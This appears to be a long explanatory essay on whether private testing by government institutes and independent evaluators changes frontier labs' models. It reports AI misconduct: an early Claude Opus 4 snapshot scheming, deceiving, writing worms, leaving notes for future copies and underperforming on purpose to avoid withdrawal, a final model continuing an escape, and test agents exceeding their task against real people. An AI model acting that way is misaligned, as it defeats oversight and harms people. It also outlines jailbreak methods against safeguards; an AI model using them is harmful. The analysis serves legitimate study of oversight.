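# Private engagements with AI labs that led to changes without a public campaign

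## What counts as a private success

A private success is a change that a frontier lab made after a private engagement, with no public campaign behind it. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Private engagement means raising a concern through a channel the public cannot see, such as a test report, a security report, a meeting or an internal objection. A public campaign is an organised effort to move a lab through press coverage, open letters, protest or published criticism. Governments, researchers, campaigners and the labs' own employees all try to influence what the labs release and with what protections, some through public campaigns and others through private engagement.

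Many people doubt that private successes amount to much, because they think labs act only when someone embarrasses them in public. Recent history gives this view some support. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from contract terms that forbade them to criticise the company, within days of press reports about the terms. Two months later Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had similar agreements. An Anthropic co-founder replied publicly that the company had recently begun removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

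Other industries supply more evidence. *Corporate campaigns work*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a researcher of social movements, cites about 3,000 new corporate welfare policies that animal advocates won in ten years, partly through petitions and protests. In a comment under the essay, a former campaigner at the Humane League, an animal charity, suggests as a rule of thumb that a company gives in when the estimated cost of withstanding the campaign is at least as high as that of meeting its demands. Switching to cage-free eggs has a known and limited cost, but falling behind in AI may not, so the campaigner feared that no affordable campaign could win meaningful safeguards. A reply made the campaigner less sure by pointing out that a race also makes small disruptions more expensive. In a footnote to the comment, the campaigner adds that if safeguards turned out to be cheap, friendly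 work behind the scenes ought to be enough.

The question matters to anyone who has found a dangerous flaw, or who works at a lab and thinks a launch unsafe, and must decide whether to write to the company or to a newspaper. If labs respond only to embarrassment, a letter wastes time and lets the company prepare its defence. If labs do respond to letters, going to the press first can do avoidable harm. A published account of a flaw can teach people to exploit it. Campaigns also tend to reward companies for looking better instead of being better, a danger that *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* compares to an AI system gaming its instructions. Employees also risk retaliation. In a paper on activism by technology workers, Abdalla credits them with ending Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, but finds such wins increasingly rare,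 in part because companies now retaliate more. Writing to the company first leaves the option of calling a reporter if the letter goes unanswered, whereas a newspaper story cannot be withdrawn.

### From training to release

A lab trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies along the way, called snapshots or, at OpenAI, checkpoints. Nobody outside the company normally sees the model at this point, so only an employee can object.

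Staff then test snapshots for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test the safeguards meant to stop misuse: refusals, classifiers (separate programs that read requests or answers and block forbidden ones), monitoring and account bans. Part of this work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A red team mainly tries to find out whether a universal jailbreak exists, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests, because an attacker who has one needs no further skill. Employees see these results before anyone else, and an objection disrupts the company least when it comes well before launch.

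Outsiders usually enter next, through pre-deployment testing, in which they test a model or its safeguards before the public can use it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Some partners run their own evaluations on early snapshots, while others check the company's methods. OpenAI chose to have its methods checked for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because the experiments involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated them. Subject specialists also test models. Biologists, for example, tried ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on their own scenarios and scored how much the models would help an expert and a novice.

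Testers often need more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI has given some of them "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful, so they can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. It has let others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may show signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Time is harder to get than access. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a limited period for the joint examination of o1 by the US and British government institutes in 2024. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

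The evidence then goes to an internal safety group. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. The group makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides and can overrule it. Outsiders have no formal role at either stage. Their report may influence the group if it arrives in time, and an adviser or a senior employee may reach the executives directly.

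When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards and often summarizes what outside testers found. By then the lab has already decided to launch, and the card serves as a record of that decision. Outsiders can still influence the lab after launch, because labs keep changing their models and safeguards. A researcher who finds a flaw in a released product can use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maker and publishing it later, usually after a fixed delay.

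### The testing bodies

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute, commonly called UK AISI, in 2025. It tests frontier models for the government but does not certify them. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, tests leading systems before and after launch, and supports companies' safety decisions. In a discussion of outside evaluators, UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to give confident assurances that a system is safe, and it values independent tests partly for "incentivising best efforts at improving safety".

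The AI Security Institute has worked most closely with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave its researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and the researchers looked for vulnerabilities that the companies could then repair. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims more broadly that this work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make deployment decisions. The institute depends on public money, so it has an incentive to describe its work as useful, and such general claims are weak evidence until someone identifies a specific flaw that was fixed.

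All of this depends on consent, and access can lapse quickly. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Within weeks, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Washington then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

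The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and also works by agreement with the labs. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. One stated purpose of the agreements is to drive "voluntary product improvements".

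CAISI's position has since weakened. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November, the centre has a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If CAISI's testers got a lab to fix a problem in the second half of 2026, the public will probably learn of it only from the lab or a leak.

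Independent evaluators do similar work without government backing. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or works against its overseers. Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has a test of practical virology. OpenAI has used all four. It offers its assessors payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. But OpenAI picks the assessors and sets the terms, which require its approval of what they publish about unreleased models.

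### Four questions for each case

Stories of private influence are easy to tell and hard to check. The same questions apply to each of them:

1. Who raised the concern, and through what channel?
2. What changed, and when?
3. Was anything public before the change?
4. Would the lab have done it anyway?

Whether an engagement was private depends on the channel used to reach the lab. An official who meets a lab's executives a week after an open letter on the same subject is helped by the letter, whatever the official believes. The channel also determines what evidence survives. Findings from a test report may be published in a system card, but an objection raised in a meeting may leave no trace unless someone talks to a journalist.

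Many private engagements go smoothly but lead to no identifiable change, and these do not count as private successes. The o1 evaluation is an example. The model solved 45% of the US institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, against 46%. Overall, the testers found o1 about level with models already on the market, apart from some extra skill in cryptography. NIST mentions no change to the model as a result, so the engagement, though perhaps useful, was not a private success. Dates matter too, because a fix made before the report cannot be a response to it.

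A fair test of whether a change was private is whether the particular problem was public before the lab acted on it. General publicity is too broad a test, because frontier labs attract constant criticism and a sceptic could attribute any decision to it. UK AISI itself grew out of a much-publicised summit. Under coordinated disclosure, a fix made before the publication deadline still counts as private, though the lab knows that publication is coming and may have acted faster because of it. The timing can also be hard to establish. An Anthropic co-founder's reply to Habryka implied that the company had started removing the contract terms before he wrote about them. If so, the change began in private, but outsiders could not tell when.

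Nobody can rerun events without the letter or the test report, so the last question rarely gets a firm answer. It is harder still when outsiders test a snapshot of a model. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to adjust their own software to compensate. A complaint about such a problem might come just before a fix that the lab had planned for months. The most persuasive evidence is a document in which the lab credits the outsider with a specific change, or an internal plan showing that the lab had planned something different until the objection arrived.

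If a lab would have fixed a problem without being asked, the person who wrote the letter doesn't get credit for the fix, which matters to anyone deciding whether to write a similar letter. The case still counts against the claim that labs act only when embarrassed, because the lab would have acted without embarrassment.

### Ranking outcomes by cost

The former campaigner's rule of thumb suggests where to look for surprises. Ignoring a private warning carries risks even without a public campaign, such as a later scandal, a lawsuit, a resignation, or a cooler relationship with a government. These risks may be enough to justify a small concession but not a large one. The table therefore orders outcomes by how much the lab gives up, from least to most. All the examples are invented.

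| Outcome | What the lab does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one flaw | Blocks a single reported method and leaves the safeguard otherwise as it was | A teacher reports that a model explains how to steal a car to anyone who claims to be a locksmith, and the lab trains it to refuse. |
| Redesigning a safeguard | Replaces or rebuilds the mechanism that failed | Testers get past a list of banned poisons by misspelling the names, and the lab swaps the list for a classifier that judges the whole request. |
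| Delaying a release | Launches later than it had planned | A safety team hears a new voice assistant read out strangers' home addresses, and the lab moves the launch from March to June. |
| Dropping a product | Abandons something it had intended to sell | An adviser persuades a lab to give up a debt-collection chatbot that it had promised to banks. |

A patch may take a few engineers a few days. A redesign takes longer and can annoy customers, since a stricter filter also blocks some innocent requests. A delay gives competitors time and postpones revenue, and dropping a product gives up the revenue altogether. These categories are rough, and a two-day delay can easily cost less than rebuilding a classifier.

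The order is also a poor guide to how much each outcome improves safety. Closing one universal jailbreak in a product with hundreds of millions of users could prevent more harm than holding back a minor model for a month. But cost is the right measure for the claim under test, because the claim's defenders can dismiss any number of patches as things a company would do to keep its product working. They would find it harder to explain why a lab gave up months of sales over a warning the public had never heard. Delays are hard to interpret, though, because products often slip for ordinary commercial and technical reasons, and a company may prefer to attribute a delay to caution.

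## Government testers: fixes reported by the labs and the institutes

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that government testers from the US CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products, and of the changes the companies had made in response. Neither company mentions an earlier public report of the weaknesses. The two accounts are unusually detailed evidence that private engagement can change a frontier lab's products. OpenAI has continued this reporting in 2026 in the system cards for its newer models.

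### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on the user's behalf. It can act on websites where the user has logged in, so anyone who took control of it could act there too. CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, mostly to measure their abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. In July 2025 it attacked the security of the product itself. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped its team understand the design, and later attacked the public version.

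The team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

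OpenAI would surely have fixed the flaws if it had known about them, since a product that lets strangers into people's accounts soon loses customers. But the company's own testing had not found them, and the attack required a mix of conventional hacking and machine-learning skills that CAISI had in one team. CAISI deserves credit for the discovery, though it probably did not need to persuade anyone to act on it. The case refutes the claim that labs act only when embarrassed, but it is less useful for predicting how a lab would respond to a report that asked for something expensive.

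### Rounds of testing at OpenAI

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and dealt with safeguards instead of software bugs. In May 2025 the institute began red-teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These layered protections include refusals, account bans and an AI model that acts as a monitor. A UK AISI team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat every layer.

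OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get, including prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, and its internal guidance on which biological requests it forbids. They could read the monitor's chain of thought to learn why an attempt had failed, which an ordinary attacker would have to guess. For some tests, OpenAI switched off individual safeguard layers so the testers could probe the others separately. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts; a real attacker might have been banned before finishing.

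In repeated rounds, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. Staff on both sides met about once a week from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also built special test configurations based on what the institute had already found.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes to the product, some with changes to policy enforcement, and others with further classifier training. In one case, the institute used manual and automated attacks to find a set of universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring, and OpenAI used the set to improve the monitoring and measure the improvement. The institute also tested the products end to end and found settings, which OpenAI then corrected, that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. Testing only the classifiers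 would have missed these settings because the material never reached a classifier.

OpenAI reports that by the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak was still possible, but it took sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts would presumably be harder to catch.

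The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a note on the same day that welcomed the two companies' accounts and referred readers to them, but added no findings. Its endorsement is some evidence that the accounts are accurate, because a government body would have reason to object if a company had invented a flaw or exaggerated a repair. But the details, including the statement of what UK AISI thought, come from OpenAI.

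Others might also have found some of the weaknesses UK AISI reported, since OpenAI cites more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, as well as help from private firms. OpenAI does not mention postponing either launch because of the institute's reports.

### The redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's work with the two institutes began with consultations and grew into regular testing. Much of it concerned Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

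Anthropic gave the testers access similar to what OpenAI had offered, with some additions. It supplied models with protections ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. It also gave them documents on the design of its safeguards and on weaknesses it already knew about, so they did not have to search without guidance. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked and tell whether a failed attempt had come close to succeeding. During critical phases the two sides were in contact every day.

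The testers found that some misleading notes in a message could get the message past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched this. They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and similar tricks, and Anthropic improved its detection to recognise the content however it was disguised. They broke up harmful text so that each piece looked harmless, and Anthropic adjusted its filters. They also built a system that refines attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account, this system had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and the company was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

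Another universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the usual detection methods missed, had a larger effect. Anthropic wrote that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that one method. Few public statements about private engagement credit outsiders so directly with causing a change.

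Anthropic gives no date for the restructuring, does not name the institute that found the jailbreak, and describes neither the old design nor the new one. It was already releasing new versions of its classifiers, so the testers may only have hastened a rebuild it had in mind anyway. Anthropic also calls the institutes' outside view of its evidence and monitoring "invaluable", but that praise is weak evidence because the company names no resulting change.

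### A classifier for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the agency to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about power stations.

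The main obstacle was secrecy, because the people who know exactly which questions would help a bomb-maker cannot share most of what they know. The agency therefore drew up a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used the list to develop and test the classifier. In preliminary tests the classifier sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time, and Anthropic then began using it on real conversations with Claude.

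The agency's contribution is clearer here than in an ordinary bug report, because Anthropic could hardly have written the list itself. Anthropic's motive is less clear. The agency's findings about Claude have stayed secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it raised an alarm or Anthropic asked for help. Anthropic also lost little business by adding the classifier, since few paying customers want help with nuclear weapons.

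### Tests that led to no reported change

Some government tests, including the joint test of o1 in 2024, have produced measurements but no reported fix. A finding such as o1's extra skill in cryptography gives engineers nothing to repair. It may affect how the lab classifies the model, and therefore which safeguards the model needs, but outsiders rarely see that happen.

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking requests, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal gain in hacking skill over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on narrow hacking tasks, though the lead was within the margin of error.

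UK AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never done. The news site The Decoder pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to poorly protected targets. OpenAI added protections against large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities because of GPT-5.5's abilities. The company does not credit either institute with that decision, and its own tests also showed that the model was capable at hacking.

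### An unverified fix for GPT-5.5

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak drew forbidden content out of the model on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it provided to UK AISI had a configuration problem, and the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

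OpenAI launched the model anyway. Private red-teaming firms had also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak those firms had confirmed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient. But UK AISI had not confirmed that OpenAI had blocked a jailbreak that had worked on every request in the test. Correcting the configuration and repeating the test might have taken days, and OpenAI does not explain why it did not wait.

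OpenAI disclosed all this in the system card it published with the model. UK AISI described the same jailbreak in its own evaluation, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. The GPT-5.5 finding therefore doesn't depend on the company's word alone, as most details in the 2025 accounts do. The finding is the clearest public example of a private report that led to changes without giving the tester any control over the launch.

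### Repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

OpenAI and UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, over several rounds. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them.

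The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop. They also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact, which matters because a jailbreak that confuses a model can make its help worthless. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

OpenAI's own experiments help explain how a lab can block every reported jailbreak and still be vulnerable to new ones. The company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. With no safeguards active, its best attack barely reduced the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, which was 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The attack succeeded 10% of the time against the early safeguards and never after further changes, but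 that was an attack OpenAI already knew about. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the company's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases, so a new jailbreak aimed at hacking had more gaps to exploit.

OpenAI set the safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on previous models, and acknowledged that this could inconvenience legitimate users. It described the stricter setting as a precaution while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt. UK AISI's success in every round may well have encouraged the decision, but OpenAI does not say so, and the US government was separately asking the company to release the model in stages.

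Labs can use jailbreaks they have already blocked to test later models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked that the model resisted jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These presumably include the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. If so, a report from 2025 may still be shaping models developed since then.

On a set of hacking jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed some of its jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so the gap may overstate the progress.

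### Did the safeguards improve?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes some of the patterns the institute has seen in studying more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert tester needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests on the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. On the later model, this took more than seven hours and required a new method, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. Once found, the jailbreaks had success rates of 98% on the earlier model and 89% on the later one.

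The institute made three similar comparisons, which the table shows alongside the first. Each figure is the expert time needed to find a strong universal jailbreak.

| What differs | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Company, both models recent | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
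| Where the model runs | 20 minutes (anyone can download it) | 5 hours (the company keeps control of it) |

The 40-fold figure shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but it compares only two models. The institute does not name them or their makers, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than improvement over time. The table's second row shows how large those differences can be. The figure also compares the time needed to apply a published attack with the time needed to invent a new one. If the earlier model's maker had blocked the published attack, the testers would have had to look for another, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

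UK AISI attributes the progress to additional layers of safeguards, including better training and real-time monitoring, and to companies working harder to find and repair universal jailbreaks. Its own reports contributed directly to the repairs, but the labs decided on the new layers. It is hard to separate the institute's influence from the labs' own decisions. For example, UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 concentrated on biological misuse, and the institute later found that defences were strongest against biological requests. Effective testing would produce that result, but the labs had already made biology a priority, which could explain both the invitation to the testers and the stronger defences.

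UK AISI also examined whether greater capability alone makes models harder to attack. In a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, people attacked AI agents of varying capability, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, a private report can help by showing a company where to direct that effort, but the company still has to be willing to do the work.

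Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 for hacking requests took six hours of work, which looks like progress compared with the ten minutes UK AISI needed for non-biological requests on an unnamed model in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the institute did not say what the 2025 requests were about. New jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 were often ready within hours, which suggests that, despite the effort spent on defence, a skilled team with inside access could still get the model to help with hacking. A novice without that access would take much longer. The institute also warns that its figures measure only whether a model answers forbidden requests, not whether the answers are accurate or a beginner could use them.

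By the time of the Trends Report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It still sees value in safeguards, because cheaper and less protected models usually gain a dangerous ability some time after the best models do, and strong defences on the leading products give governments and businesses that time to prepare. On that view, each fix that a government tester prompts gives them more time, even if someone finds another jailbreak the following month.

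### What the labs gave up

This record is stronger than most claims of private influence. It includes specific flaws and the changes that followed, and OpenAI gives the month for some of the work. The institutes have publicly welcomed the accounts and not disputed them.

The companies chose what to include, however, and in September 2025 both published only flaws that they had fixed or were using to improve their defences. A lab that had ignored a report would have had little reason to mention it, and an institute that depends on the lab's consent would have had reason to keep quiet. The 2026 system cards deserve more trust on this point, because OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round or that the institute had not verified the last repairs to GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have expected the institute to publish the results anyway, but the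 disclosure would still be an effect of independent testing.

The changes took modest amounts of the labs' time and money. Most were patches or adjustments to classifiers, and the main exception is Anthropic's restructured safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports delaying a launch because CAISI or UK AISI found a weakness, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the institute could finish its checks. The fixes are therefore compatible with the view that labs will not give up much money or time without public pressure.

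The sceptic can also argue that a government institute has more influence than an ordinary correspondent, because the state behind it can pass laws and control exports. Stan noted that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A lab might therefore take more care over a report from CAISI than over one from a university researcher who found the same flaw. But government power works without a public campaign, so these cases still count against the view that only campaigns get labs to change. They are weaker evidence that a private letter from someone without official backing would succeed.

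### Interrupted access in 2026

The cycle of testing and repair also depends on testers getting models in time. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's request that both companies hold back new models. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

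Three more models came out on 22 September, before the dispute ended: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites press reports indicating that UK AISI would not get to test them. Neither company confirmed this.

In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened the limits on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

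The British government said on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models but declined to promise that the arrangement would last. If the institute did miss the September launches, it could look for weaknesses in those models only after customers had started using them, as CAISI had done with ChatGPT Agent.

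## Independent evaluators: advice recorded in release documents

Apollo Research, METR and other independent evaluators lack the government institutes' state backing, so their record better shows what a well-argued private report can achieve. They still depend on the labs for access, and most of the evidence of their influence comes from the labs' own system cards. That evidence is more credible when a lab publishes advice against using its own model, because it gains nothing obvious by doing so.

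### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early snapshot for sabotage, covering both the model's tendency and its ability to work against the people running it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models includes Apollo's summary of the results.

Apollo largely used methods from its earlier research, which put a model in simulated situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. Most tests used a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model at the start of every conversation) that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". The snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It also schemed more proactively than earlier models and sometimes kept up the deception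 when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers. It could also perform badly on purpose when it found that a good result would lead to its withdrawal.

The snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo gave this advice even though it did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. It judged that the worms and forgeries would probably have failed, and it found the snapshot worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude. Advising against internal use goes further than warning against a launch, because employees often use a new model for some time before customers do, and may let it handle the company's own code.

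Anthropic replied that its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot. It attributed the results "largely but not entirely" to early versions of the model obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. In simulations, when a system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and tried extensively to find weapons-grade nuclear material. When a prompt told it to help a medical app sell sham products, it complied in almost every case. A model with this fault would naturally do badly on tests that instruct it to pursue a goal at any cost.

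While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data but didn't think the omission was the whole cause, and it also had to change its training methods in several other ways. Anthropic reports that the final model very rarely obeys such prompts. When it does, someone has usually also written the opening of its replies, often on every turn.

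Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed the model would now behave roughly like models already in use, based on similar scenarios it had run with an automated auditing tool. This is real evidence, but it comes from the company that wanted to launch the model, and some of Anthropic's other results were less reassuring. When a system prompt said the final model had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic regarded this as a form of excessive obedience too. It had added specific countermeasures only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present at release.

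### Did the advice change the release?

Apollo raised its concern privately, in a test report that Anthropic commissioned, and the public first learned of the concern and the fault from the system card. Anthropic changed the model's training and greatly reduced the fault, but it gives no dates for Apollo's report or the repairs, so outsiders cannot tell which came first.

There are reasons to think the advice mattered. Apollo had tested other companies' models with similar methods, so it could tell Anthropic that the snapshot was unusual among frontier models as well as worse than the previous Claude. Anthropic called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". Apollo also explicitly recommended against any deployment, which is harder for executives to dismiss than a list of worrying transcripts. Anthropic did not release the snapshot to the public in the state Apollo had tested.

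The case that Apollo only confirmed work already under way is stronger. Anthropic says its staff had made the same observations, and it credits its own investigation with finding the missing dataset. It does not credit Apollo with any repair, although four months later it credited government testers with prompting it to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic would also have had to fix the fault for commercial reasons, since businesses don't want a customer-service program that will order fentanyl if instructed to. Apollo probably added urgency and a useful comparison, but it was not the reason for the fix.

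If so, the case provides little evidence about whether outsiders can influence a lab, though Anthropic did fix a serious fault that the public did not know about.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, thought the system card was good overall but called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive advice against deployment and then not rehire it for the final evaluations. The commenter added that companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them are far worse.

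The criticism is hard to answer. Anthropic itself thought that excessive obedience did not explain all of Apollo's results, and repeating the tests would have shown how much scheming remained once that fault was gone. An obvious fault can also hide subtle ones, because evaluators keep running into it and have less time to look further. Anthropic could reply that skipping a retest carried limited risk, since Apollo had not considered the snapshot capable of catastrophic harm. That is a fair argument for releasing the model, but Anthropic could still have repeated the tests afterwards and published the results.

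Apollo's advice was not formally binding. Anthropic's policy required it to assess a new model's abilities in hacking, autonomous work and fields such as biological weapons, and to match its safeguards to the results. Apollo contributed to the wider assessment of deception, which Anthropic described as a first pilot. Anthropic reports no delay to deployment and no rule for what happens when an outside evaluator advises against it.

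### The review of gpt-oss

Outside advice had a clearer effect on the testing of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI cannot ban users or repair safeguards once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so it had to estimate before release how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Its researchers trained a version to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to know whether the resulting model would reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

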